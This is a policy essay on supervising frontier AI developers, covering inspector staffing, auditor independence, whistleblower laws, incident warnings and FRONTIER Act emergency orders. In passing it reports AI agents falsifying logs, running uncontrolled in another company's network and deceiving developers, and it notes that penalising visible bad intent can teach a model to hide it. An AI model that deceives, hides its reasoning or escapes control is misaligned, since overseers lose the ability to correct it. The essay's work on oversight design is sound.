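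Banks get more people. The same essay reports that in 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 assigned to each of the eight largest American bank groups, or 120 to 160 people in all. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, puts the total number of examiners at more than 3,000 in the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and over 2,300 at the Federal Reserve. It says that the largest banks each deal with hundreds of examiners, but it calls this evidence anecdotal and has an interest in making supervision look heavy. Those hundreds also come from several agencies, so the figure can be consistent with a Federal Reserve team of 20.

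Bank examiners spend most of their time reading the reports that banks send them daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly. They also meet managers and ask how they reached particular decisions. They usually start with the bank's own system for controlling risk, and examine the underlying data when an answer looks wrong. The Comptroller's office tends to station staff permanently at banks, but examiners can work without this, and British regulators generally do.

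In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes applying this method to AI. By law, companies could train models above a certain size only if they accepted supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, attend meetings, interview staff and request more information whenever something worried them. At first they might only spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes or revoke a licence. Wills argues that government would gain expertise without having to write rigid rules too early.

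Frontier AI resembles banking and nuclear power in several ways. An accident could do great harm, the companies are complicated, and there are few enough of them to give each its own team of inspectors. Conditions can also deteriorate between scheduled reviews, which is the main reason for monitoring them continuously.

However, AI lacks the established risk measures that older industries use. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a reactor core is likely to suffer damage, and bankers have standard measures of possible losses. AI inspectors have no accepted estimate of the chance that a model will escape its developer's control, so two competent inspectors may disagree about the same evidence.

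Physical presence also matters less, because most of the evidence is on computers. Inspectors could read many logs remotely, although they should examine the most sensitive files on the company's premises to avoid creating new copies. AI agents also leave written records of work that human colleagues might settle in conversation, which should help inspectors, provided the agents cannot alter the records.

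### Staffing for five developers

The estimates below assume five developers and a cost of $400,000 a year for each inspector, including salary, equipment and office support. The estimate for the nuclear model also assumes one main site per developer. The estimate for the heaviest banking model uses 200 people, a cautious reading of "hundreds".

| Model | Staff per developer | Staff for five | Yearly cost |
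|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear residents | 2 | 10 | $4 million |
| One team the size of METR's at Anthropic | 6 | 30 | $12 million |
| Federal Reserve teams, 2014 | 15–20 | 75–100 | $30–40 million |
| All examiners at a very large bank | 200 | 1,000 | $400 million |

Ten resident inspectors would be too few. A resident inspector at a nuclear plant monitors a design that changes slowly and can rely on a large agency for support. An AI office would not have that support at first. Two people at a developer could attend important meetings, but they could not also test models for biological and hacking risks.

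METR's team of six is probably too small as well. Jacob Krell of the cybersecurity company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that people with an employee's access also receive as many documents as an employee does. The team could spend most of its time keeping up with the reading. It can still find serious problems in the areas it examines, so its reports should identify those areas.

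A team of 18 looks more realistic. It might have five people following training runs and internal use, four testing dangerous capabilities, three on security, three on the safety framework and management, and three analysing logs. Five such teams would have 90 people. Another ten could study one question across all the developers, bringing the total to 100. That is two and a half times the 40 people who worked on AI safety at the EU AI Office before its powers took effect.

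Finding 100 people who understand frontier models and will accept a public salary would be harder than funding them. A very large developer under the FRONTIER Act has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. A team of 20 would cost $8 million a year, roughly 0.24 percent of that. Government could recover the cost by charging developers fees, as it commonly does with banks.

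### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

An accounting firm with hundreds of clients can lose one without much harm. But if a licensed verifier has only five developers as potential clients, losing one over a harsh report could threaten its survival.

Voluntary arrangements already raise this problem. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it still has the partnership to lose. Anthropic was also discussing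 pilots in which nonprofit evaluators would use their own money, which would avoid payment by the host but leave the work dependent on donors.

The FRONTIER Act would address conflicts of interest through licensing rules and a yearly review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. The GAO would examine licensed verifiers' independence from the AI industry and recommend changes. Its review would not cover large developers' annual auditors or unlicensed embedded evaluators. The first report would be due a year after the bill became law, when verifiers might have barely started work.

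As a stronger remedy, officials would collect the fees in a common fund and assign verifiers themselves. A developer could object to a verifier with a real conflict of interest, but it could not choose the friendliest candidate or punish a critical one by withholding payment.

### Inspectors who come to share the company's view

Putting the government in charge of payment doesn't remove the danger of *regulatory capture*, in which officials serve the industry's interests at the public's expense. An inspector may hope for a better-paid job at the company. The essay on dedicated supervision also describes cultural capture, in which inspectors spend so long among the company's staff that they adopt the staff's assumptions. Outsiders may not notice either kind of capture, because inspectors have wide discretion and work largely in secret.

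The essay quotes remedies that Wills collected from other industries. Agencies can move supervisors to another company at least every five years and make them wait several years before taking a job with a company they supervised. They can also bring in outside reviewers or appoint someone to argue against the supervisors' conclusions, and several agencies can supervise the same company.

Rotating inspectors reduces a team's capacity while replacements learn the job. If a team of 20 changes completely every five years, four people leave each year. If each replacement needs six months to become useful, the team loses two person-years of work annually, or 10 percent of its capacity. Rotating every two years would raise the loss to 25 percent. Five years is a long time in AI, so three might be a reasonable compromise, with a loss of about 17 percent. A long ban on industry jobs would make recruitment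 harder, particularly for young engineers.

Examining one subject at every developer may therefore be the best early check. If the cross-company group found that four teams reported weak monitoring and the fifth praised a similar system, managers would have a specific reason to look at the fifth team.

### Access withdrawn after criticism

A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can decline to renew their agreement, or let them stay but show them less. Apollo Research's work at OpenAI is a four-month pilot, so an unwelcome first report could affect whether there is a second agreement. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

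Evaluators also depend on employees who feel safe talking to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

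A legal right of access is the most reliable remedy, and the FRONTIER Act would give one to auditors and licensed verifiers. Until such a law exists, access agreements could run for at least two years and require both sides to tell a public office promptly if access narrows or ends. They could also list the subjects that employees may discuss with evaluators without asking permission. The FRONTIER Act needs a similar notice rule, because a developer could meet the access requirements and still replace a verifier that criticizes it with a more agreeable one.

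## Employees and outsiders as sources

Managers control most of what a monitoring office learns through reports, audits and inspections. They write the filings, hire the auditors and usually decide which staff officials meet. A manager may deliberately leave out a danger, or may not know about it because subordinates played it down.

Suppose an engineer's warning must pass through three managers and a company lawyer before it reaches officials, and each of them passes on 80 percent of the warnings they receive. Only 41 percent get through (0.8^4). Now suppose 20 people at the company know about the problem and each has a 10 percent chance of telling officials directly. The chance that at least one does is 88 percent (1 − 0.9^20). If the law protects only three of the 20 and the others keep quiet, the chance falls to 27 percent. Colleagues are often afraid of the same things, so their decisions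 aren't independent and the true chances are probably lower.

Financial regulators have relied on insiders for years. Koivula and Koch, in a guide to European whistleblowing law, credit the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) with more than $6.3 billion in penalties since 2010. Koch founded a group that supports AI whistleblowers, so he has a stake in the subject. The SEC pays informants a share of large penalties. None of the AI laws and bills below provides for such payments.

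Different people can supply different facts:

| Source | What they may know |
|---|---|
| Staff and contractors | That a team repeated a test until the model passed, or switched off a monitor to meet a deadline |
| Victims of an attack | When the agents entered, which files they opened and what stopped them |
| Independent researchers | A way round a public model's safeguards, or the same fault in several companies' models |
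| Customers who build on a model | A change in behaviour after an update, or a fault that the developer has ignored |

### What a channel for employees needs

Protection has to cover contractors and former staff. Contractors often run tests or maintain computer systems, and people who have left may be the most willing to talk. The embedded evaluators described in the previous section need protection too, although they work for other organisations.

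Employees also need protection when they report a danger that doesn't involve breaking the law. In the virus case, the company might have promised so little in its safety framework that it could release the model without breaking the promise. A biologist who told officials would then be reporting lawful conduct, and a statute that covered only reports of violations would not protect them.

The person who receives a report must be able to understand it. Suppose an engineer writes that her team is penalising a model whenever a monitor finds a bad intention in its written reasoning. A specialist would see that this could teach the model to hide its intentions, but a lawyer answering a general hotline might mistake the report for a disagreement about engineering.

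The office can expose a source without naming them. If only six people have seen a test result, an official who asks the company for it a day after receiving a tip has almost revealed the source. The office can reduce this risk by asking for all the test results from that quarter, or by asking several developers the same question.

An employee who suffers retaliation needs a quick remedy that covers what the company took away. At an AI company, most of that loss may be shares, so a law that mentions only wages could lead to a long dispute over whether shares are covered.

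### The laws and bills compared

California's protections are in a part of SB 53, reproduced by AGORA, that amends the state's labour code. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, quoted in DATUREX's *Art. 87 AI Act* (2024), applies the 2019 Whistleblowing Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The two U.S. federal texts are the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, and one section of the House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the June discussion draft.

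| | SB 53 | EU directive and reporting tool | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Tool open since November 2025; legal protection since 2 August 2026 | Pending in the Senate | Never introduced; the FRONTIER Act left this section out |
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Staff, contractors, suppliers, shareholders, job applicants and former workers | Current and former employees and contractors | Current and former employees and contractors |
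| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or weak security around advanced AI | A breach of federal law on AI, and possibly some dangers |
| Outside recipients | State attorney general and federal authorities | National authorities and the AI Office; the public in some cases | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress |
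| Anonymous channel | Inside large developers | Online, to the AI Office | None | None |
| Burden of proof | Employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment; developer must then give clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway | Employer must show that its action was unrelated to the report | Follows an aviation whistleblower law, with a test like California's | Follows the same aviation law |
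| Main remedies | Court orders and legal fees, besides remedies under other state laws | Reinstatement and back pay | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |

SB 53 is strict with employers but protects few people. Its definition of a protected employee probably covers a security engineer who handles incidents but not a colleague who trains the models, and it excludes contractors. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a violation, but not a danger that breaks no law. New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, covers contractors and former employees and protects them when they tell a public body about a substantial and specific danger. California could adopt the same approach.

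SB 53's list of recipients also leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports. An employee who wants legal protection must go to the attorney general, who may pass the report on.

The law's internal channel is better designed. Large developers must let covered employees report anonymously, tell them every month how the investigation is going, and show the reports to officers and directors every quarter. An executive accused in a report doesn't get to see it. Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights. Luskin (2025) welcomed this duty in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, despite her criticism of the law.

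The EU has the best official channel. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts documents and anonymous reports in any EU language, and officials can question a source through a secure inbox without learning who the source is. Those who may use it include contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

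Using the tool doesn't guarantee protection. Koivula and Koch explain that the directive applies only where EU law governs the working relationship. An engineer in San Francisco with an American contract could report to Brussels and have no European remedy if the company dismissed her. Koivula and Koch also think it is unclear whether the directive covers risks that arise only from internal deployment, and they expect reports to national authorities to have the strongest protection. They wrote before the directive covered the AI Act, and courts have had little time since then to settle either point.

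The Senate bill would protect the most people in the United States and stop companies from using contracts or compulsory arbitration to remove those people's rights. It has sponsors from both parties, and 22 groups wrote to the committee chairman to support it, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But Grassley's attempt to pass it by unanimous consent in late September failed, and Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as still pending on 5 November. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it. A larger House package, H.R. 8516, also includes support for AI whistleblowers, Broadband Breakfast reported.

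The House draft copied most of the Senate bill but removed two important grounds for reporting, weak security and failure to respond to a danger. It did refer to a statute that protects civil servants who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A court might extend that protection to AI engineers, but they shouldn't have to risk their jobs to learn whether it covers them.

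The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section. An employee could send the new Under Secretary an incident report as a member of the public, but the bill would not stop the company from firing her for it. Trahan's revision is an obvious place to restore the protections, preferably in the Senate's wording. States have had trouble filling the gap. Utah's HB 286 would have let whistleblowers sue, but it died in the state senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

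### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or mention that they had made the promise. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused, said the shares made up at least 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed by the clause and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise.

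An official channel might have revealed the agreements earlier, since many former employees had seen them and one anonymous copy would have been enough. But staff would have needed to know that they could not lose their shares for talking to officials. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policies protected such disclosures.

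SB 53 now forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, and the Senate bill would extend similar protection to former staff nationwide. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) cites restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements as a reason for the bill.

Neither text would have fully solved the problem. Both cover only reports to officials or within the company, so a developer could still pay former employees not to criticise it in public. An anti-retaliation rule also may not help someone who loses shares for refusing to sign an agreement, because that person hasn't reported anything yet. A monitoring office could address this by requiring developers to submit their standard employment and exit agreements.

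### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who had done pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and announced it on X. According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, he wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that executives and senior researchers expressed fears in private but toned them down for the press. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan.

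SB 53 was in force by then, but it would probably not have protected Coxon if he had taken his concerns to the attorney general, because his job was to train models, not to manage the risk of incidents. His post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* published at length in Turkish, also did not accuse either company of breaking a particular law. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (2026). His complaint was about the race itself. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills (2026) in the *Scoop* interview. Even the Senate bill might not cover a warning that general, because it requires a "specific" danger.

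A confidential channel would not have served his main purpose either, which was to persuade the public and other researchers. He believed that no company could safely build AI that surpasses people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

Officials could have learned more from Coxon than his readers did. He said developments could be out of control by the end of 2027. In a private interview, an official with technical training could have asked which internal results led him to that date, who else had seen them, and what his managers said about them. Coxon could have answered in more detail than he could safely publish, if the law protected him.

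An office could therefore offer a confidential interview to every technical employee who leaves a frontier developer, without waiting for a complaint. If 300 people a year accepted, two-hour interviews would take 600 hours, about a third of one official's working year. Most interviews would probably reveal nothing urgent. But if ten people from one company separately described pressure to shorten tests, the office would have a good reason to ask for the test records.

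### Victims, researchers and customers

Victims may notice an attack before the developer does, as Hugging Face did in July, but they often can't tell whose AI system was responsible. An office should therefore let victims submit its reporting form without naming the developer.

European complaint procedures are less flexible. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires complainants to identify themselves, name the country of the incident and describe the alleged breach in detail. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, anyone with grounds for a complaint may use the tool, but only about a system that the AI Office supervises directly. A hospital that found an unknown AI agent in its records might not be able to show that the agent meets this condition. Companies that build products on another developer's model have a separate route, described in the European Commission's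 *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models*, but it isn't anonymous either, so a small firm that depends on one developer may hesitate to complain about it.

Researchers and journalists uncovered important facts in 2026, including the agents' falsified logs and the hijacked German website. OpenAI had allowed METR and Redwood Research to investigate. But a researcher who tests a model's safeguards without permission may break the company's terms of use, and could lose access to the model or face a lawsuit.

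American researchers also have to consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't prevent a company from suing, and it may not cover someone testing whether a model will help make a virus. Whistleblower laws are little help here because their protections generally require a working relationship with the company.

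Researchers need their own safe harbour. It should bar lawsuits and account closures over good-faith tests, and let researchers tell the monitoring office about a danger before they tell the developer. In return, they would have to avoid damaging systems or collecting customers' data, stop once they had demonstrated the fault, and give the developer time to fix it before publishing. Breaking into a company's private network would remain illegal. Researchers would also need a secure way to send dangerous results, since a full transcript of a model's advice on pathogens could help an attacker.

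### Secrets, grievances and trust

Companies can reasonably worry that employees will hand over more than they need to. An office that stored training methods and security plans would attract foreign spies. European law allows a whistleblower to disclose a trade secret only when this is necessary to reveal a breach and serves the public interest. A 2016 US federal law lets people give trade secrets to officials in confidence to report a suspected violation, but it doesn't clearly cover dangers that break no law. The office can reduce the risk by asking employees to describe a document and say where it is, then demanding it from the company. This works only if the office has the power to demand documents.

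Some reports will come from people with a grudge. An engineer who is angry about a missed promotion may still be right that someone switched off a monitor, and officials can check the logs to find out. A source's finances are also a poor guide to motive. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which suggests that he wasn't acting for money, but Kanchwala notes that Coxon still held shares in OpenAI, a competitor. SB 53 protects employees who have "reasonable cause" for their belief, whatever their motive, though developers may still discipline them for unrelated misconduct. Officials can likewise judge a report by whether its facts are correct.

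The hardest problem is that many employees may trust journalists more than agencies. A journalist can publish within days and is independent of the government. Staff who heard that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments may doubt that the government would act on a tip. None of the American texts protects an employee who goes to the press. The EU directive does in some cases, including when the authorities have not responded properly within three months or when the public is in imminent danger. Three months is a long time in AI, so an American law could set the limit at 30 days.

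Private groups can help employees who aren't ready to approach either. Koivula and Koch describe a service called Third Opinion, run by Koch's organisation, which puts anonymous questions to experts without asking for confidential information. Another group, Psst, stores encrypted accounts of employees' concerns and can wait to contact an employee until someone else raises a similar concern, so nobody has to come forward first.

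An office can earn trust by replying to every report and publishing how many it received and what it did about them. From January 2027, California's attorney general must give the legislature and governor a yearly summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed.

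## Turning information into a warning and a response

An incident report, an auditor's finding or an employee's tip can alert a monitoring office to a danger, but this helps a hospital with vulnerable computers only if the office warns the hospital or someone who can protect it. SB 53 would allow California's emergency office to file away an alarming report and mention it only months later, in an anonymized annual summary.

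### The steps and their deadlines

An office has to receive a report, sort it by urgency, verify it, decide what to do, warn people and refer the problem to someone with power to act. No law or bill described so far sets deadlines for all six steps. The table lists suggested deadlines, counted from when the report arrives. In an acute case, harm has begun or could begin within days, as when an AI agent is running uncontrolled in another company's network. The virus result from earlier sections is a slower case because the model was still months from release.

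| Step | Decision | Acute case | Slower case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive | Does the report identify the model, the danger and a person to call? | 1 hour | 1 working day |
| Sort | How many people could the danger hurt, how soon, and could anyone undo the harm? | 4 hours | 3 working days |
| Verify | Do logs, a repeat test or a second source support the report? | 24 hours, as far as possible | 3 weeks |
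| Decide | Does the evidence justify a private warning, a public one or a request for an emergency order? | 30 hours | 4 weeks |
| Warn | Who receives which details? | 36 hours | 5 weeks |
| Hand over | Which named person now owns the problem, and when will that person report back? | 48 hours | 6 weeks |

To meet the acute timetable, the office needs a duty officer at night and at weekends. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, began on a Saturday. The office must also warn people before it has finished checking the information. A useful early warning separates what officials have confirmed from what they suspect, and gives a time for the next update.

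Handing a case over to another agency is the easiest step to neglect. If the office sends the same message to three agencies, each may assume that another is dealing with it. The office should keep a case open until one named person accepts it, and take it to a minister if nobody has accepted it by a set deadline.

### A worked design from 2024

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) designed a warning system for the US government after interviewing 66 experts. They define a dual-use capability as something an AI model can do that poses a serious risk to security or public safety but may also help defenders. They borrowed the method from cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a software flaw usually tells the maker privately and gives it time to prepare a fix before publishing the finding.

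The design has three roles. *Finders* discover the capability, and may be the developer's staff, outside evaluators, independent researchers or government testers. A *coordinator*, preferably a government office, collects the reports, sorts them and passes on the important ones. *Defenders* are the agencies and companies that can reduce the danger. The coordinator would send each report to a standing working group for that kind of risk, so officials would already know which agencies to call in an emergency.

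O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case:

1. Partway through training, a developer finds that its model has become much better at breaking into the computers that run critical infrastructure.
2. The developer tells the coordinator, which passes the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the lead agency for that risk.
3. CISA repeats the evaluation, finds the result alarming and alerts the National Security Council, which coordinates the federal response to emergencies.
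4. Meanwhile the developer strengthens the security around the model and restricts its use.
5. Federal agencies and the developer use the model to find weaknesses in several kinds of infrastructure, and the operators repair them.
6. A year later a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks, with little effect.

The scenario ends well because a year passes between the discovery and the attack. If the hostile state had needed only two months, many operators would still have been waiting for repairs. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their system gives defenders time only while attackers either don't know that the capability exists or can't get a model that has it. The second condition fails if such a model is stolen or openly published. If the danger is a model escaping control, the system also depends on the developer's own security.

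Health officials can handle a biological risk and CISA a hacking one, but no federal agency is clearly responsible for a model that deceives its developer or acts on its own. O'Brien and colleagues would have the coordinator lead on such cases until it found a better-suited body to take over. The Hugging Face break-in was partly a case of this kind, so the coordinator would need its own specialists and could not simply forward messages.

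They estimated in 2024 that the office would receive 100 to 1,000 reports a year, or about seven to 67 per staff member, and need 15 staff and about $8 million a year. The higher figure now looks more likely, since California's attorney general has counted 80 known incidents at OpenAI alone. To save time, O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted senders an electronic signature that marks their reports as high priority. This would help with reports from developers, but a hospital reporting its first AI intrusion would wait in the ordinary queue. The office should therefore prioritize reports more by the urgency of the danger than by the sender's record.

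Several interviewees worried about dangers that grow slowly. A model might become slightly better at virology every month without any single result seeming to justify an alert. The working groups could watch for this by comparing each new result with one from a year earlier as well as the previous one.

### Whom to warn, and why

| Recipient | What the warning is for | What the recipient needs to know |
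|---|---|---|
| Ministers and senior officials | Using legal powers, money or diplomacy | The likely harm, how sure officials are, and the decision to make |
| Legislators | Changing the law, or questioning officials who have not acted | What happened, who knew and which powers were missing |
| Other developers | Checking their own models for the same fault or ability | The behaviour and how to test for it, without the first company's training methods |
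| Infrastructure operators and suppliers | Repairing software, disconnecting systems or screening orders | Signs of an attack and the steps that stop it |
| Foreign governments | Protecting their own systems, and not mistaking an accident for an attack | Where the danger came from and whether it is still active |
| The public | Protecting themselves, and judging whether officials are doing their job | Plain instructions and an honest account of what is uncertain |

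The most useful recipient of a warning may have nothing to do with AI. In the virus case, companies that make DNA to order could screen more strictly for the sequences that the model helps people design. They could start before the model's release and would not need to know which developer built it.

A public announcement of a weakness also informs attackers, so an office would normally warn the people who can repair it first and the public later. However, if criminals are already using the weakness, secrecy mainly keeps victims uninformed and spares the developer embarrassment. To guard against needless secrecy, the rules could require officials who send a private warning to set a date for public notice, perhaps 30 days later, and to give written reasons for any extension.

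Warning an allied government is fairly simple if someone has the duty to do it. Without that duty, warnings can be delayed, as when Australia waited weeks to hear about its Medicare portal. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using existing arrangements, such as the Five Eyes intelligence partnership between the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

A rival government is harder to warn, because a message from Washington to Beijing about a dangerous model would reveal something about what American companies can build. But if an American AI agent escaped into a Chinese power company's systems and Washington kept quiet, Beijing might mistake the accident for a deliberate attack.

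Axios reported that on 25 September 2026, after President Trump's summit with President Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. China's statement called the arrangement the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". An agreement to talk does not ensure that a duty officer in one capital can reach a counterpart in the other at any hour. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline, created in 1963, send test messages every hour to check that it works. Until either government publishes a procedure or a test result for the AI channel, it is safer to assume that the channel is not yet working.

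### Duties to warn and permissions to warn

Existing laws mostly permit officials to warn but don't require it, so an official can stay silent without breaking the law. Two bills in Congress would create duties to warn, under which an official would have to send the warning or explain why they didn't.

| Provision | Who tells whom | Trigger | Deadline | Duty or permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 90 | Scientific panel tells the AI Office | Suspicion of a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk | None in the article | Permission |
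| SB 53, passing on reports | California officials tell the legislature, governor, federal government or state agencies | A critical safety incident report | None | Permission |
| SB 53, yearly summary | Emergency office tells the legislature and governor | A new year, from January 2027 | Yearly | Duty, without developers' names |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Commerce secretary tells ten congressional leaders and committee chairs | A report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm | 48 hours after receipt | Duty |
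| FRONTIER Act (bill), referral | Licensed verification organisation tells the commerce secretary | Weak safeguards that pose an imminent catastrophic risk | 72 hours after reaching that conclusion | Duty |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), yearly report | Under Secretary tells Congress and the president | A new year, from January 2028 | Yearly | Duty, without developers' names |

The European provision lets a panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office send a warning called a *qualified alert*. The panel must describe the facts, give its reasons and name a contact at the developer. The Commission may then investigate, after informing a board of representatives from the member states. Sending an alert and acting on it are both optional. An alert still puts some pressure on the Commission, because an official who ignores a written warning from independent scientists may later have to defend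 that choice.

California's SB 53 requires officials who pass on a report to "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. It does not require them to consider the risks of withholding the report. The yearly summary can help legislators see patterns, but it comes too late to stop an attack. It also omits developers' names, so readers cannot tell whether ten incidents came from ten companies or from one.

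Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act has the clearest duty to warn, but only Congress must be warned. Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the commerce secretary would notify the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the chairs of six committees. Legislators can hold a hearing or call the developer, but they cannot, for example, repair a hospital's software. The bill allows but does not require the secretary to share reports with other agencies.

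The bill also has a gap for slower dangers, because the 48-hour rule applies only when a report presents an imminent or ongoing risk. The secretary must notify Congress of supplemental reports within 30 days, but no rule covers a first report about a serious danger that is not yet imminent. The virus result might therefore reach Congress only if the developer later sent more information. LegiScan's *US HB9477* (2026) lists one Republican sponsor for the bill, which faces the same 3 January deadline as the FRONTIER Act.

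Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to raise the alarm falls on licensed verifiers, which only very large developers must hire. For other developers, the Under Secretary must review incident reports but does not have to warn anyone about them. If the laboratory with no revenue reported that it had lost control of a model, the Under Secretary could review the report without telling anyone else. The 72-hour period also starts only when the verifier reaches a conclusion, so a hesitant verifier could keep studying the evidence without missing the deadline.

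Legislators could close most of these gaps with one general rule. Officials with good reason to believe that a frontier model puts a person or organisation at risk of serious harm would have to warn them within 48 hours or record in writing why they had not. An inspector general could read those records every year.

### False alarms

Most reports will describe nothing grave, so even a careful screen will produce many false alarms. Suppose an office receives 200 reports a year, of which two are grave. Its first screen catches 90 percent of the grave reports and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. On average, it flags 1.8 grave reports (2 × 0.9) and 9.9 others (198 × 0.05). About 15 percent of its 11.7 alarms a year are real.

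The office could add a second check, done by different people using different evidence. If this check passes 90 percent of the grave reports that reach it and 10 percent of the harmless ones, 1.62 grave reports and 0.99 harmless ones remain. About 62 percent of the alarms would then be real, but the office would miss more of the grave reports than it would with one check.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Alarms a year | Share that are real | Grave reports missed |
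|---|---|---|---|
| First screen flags the report | 11.7 | 15% | 10% |
| Both checks flag the report | 2.6 | 62% | 19% |
| Either check flags the report | 30.7 | 6% | 1% |

If two grave reports arrive each year, the first screen alone misses about one every five years. Requiring both checks to agree increases that to about one every two and a half years. The rule in the last row, which needs the second check to examine all 200 reports, misses almost no grave reports but raises an alarm every 12 days. People who receive that many warnings, nearly all of them false, may soon stop reading them.

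The office can require different levels of confidence for different responses, because some cost more than others. Suppose a reported danger, if real, would cause $1 billion in damage. Asking hospitals to install a repair would prevent the damage and cost $20 million. Taking a popular model offline would also prevent it, but would cost the model's customers $500 million. A response makes financial sense when the chance that the danger is real, multiplied by $1 billion, exceeds the response's cost. That chance must be above 2% for the repair and above 50% for taking the model offline.

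At 15 percent, the expected damage is about $150 million, which easily justifies the repair but not the shutdown. At 62 percent, it is $620 million, which justifies both. An office could therefore send private warnings after the first screen, but issue public warnings and request emergency orders only after an alarm passes the second check.

Officials should also keep a watch list of reports that pass the first screen but fail the second. There would be about nine of these a year, and roughly 2 percent of them would be grave, twice the rate among all reports.

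These error rates are invented, and real ones would be hard to measure because grave cases are so rare. The calculation also assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. If both teams rely on the same summary from the developer, a misleading summary will fool both. A second team that repeats the test or reads the original logs adds much more than one that rereads the report.

More reporting can also make alarms less reliable. Suppose the office received 1,000 reports, the top of O'Brien and colleagues' range, and still only two were grave. The first screen would flag about 52 reports, and only 3 percent of those would be grave. This is another reason to put minor events, such as a model cheating on a test, in a quarterly table.

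### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

A warning is enough when its recipient can remove the danger and wants to, but when a developer refuses to act, somebody needs the power to compel it to. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could limit the order to certain users, purposes or conditions. In the virus case, an order could keep the model off the market while letting the developer's safety staff continue to test it.

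The text before the U.S. House of Representatives sets out two stages. A *provisional order* needs only a preliminary judgement. The secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to allow it. A *final order* needs a written finding with the facts and reasons behind it.

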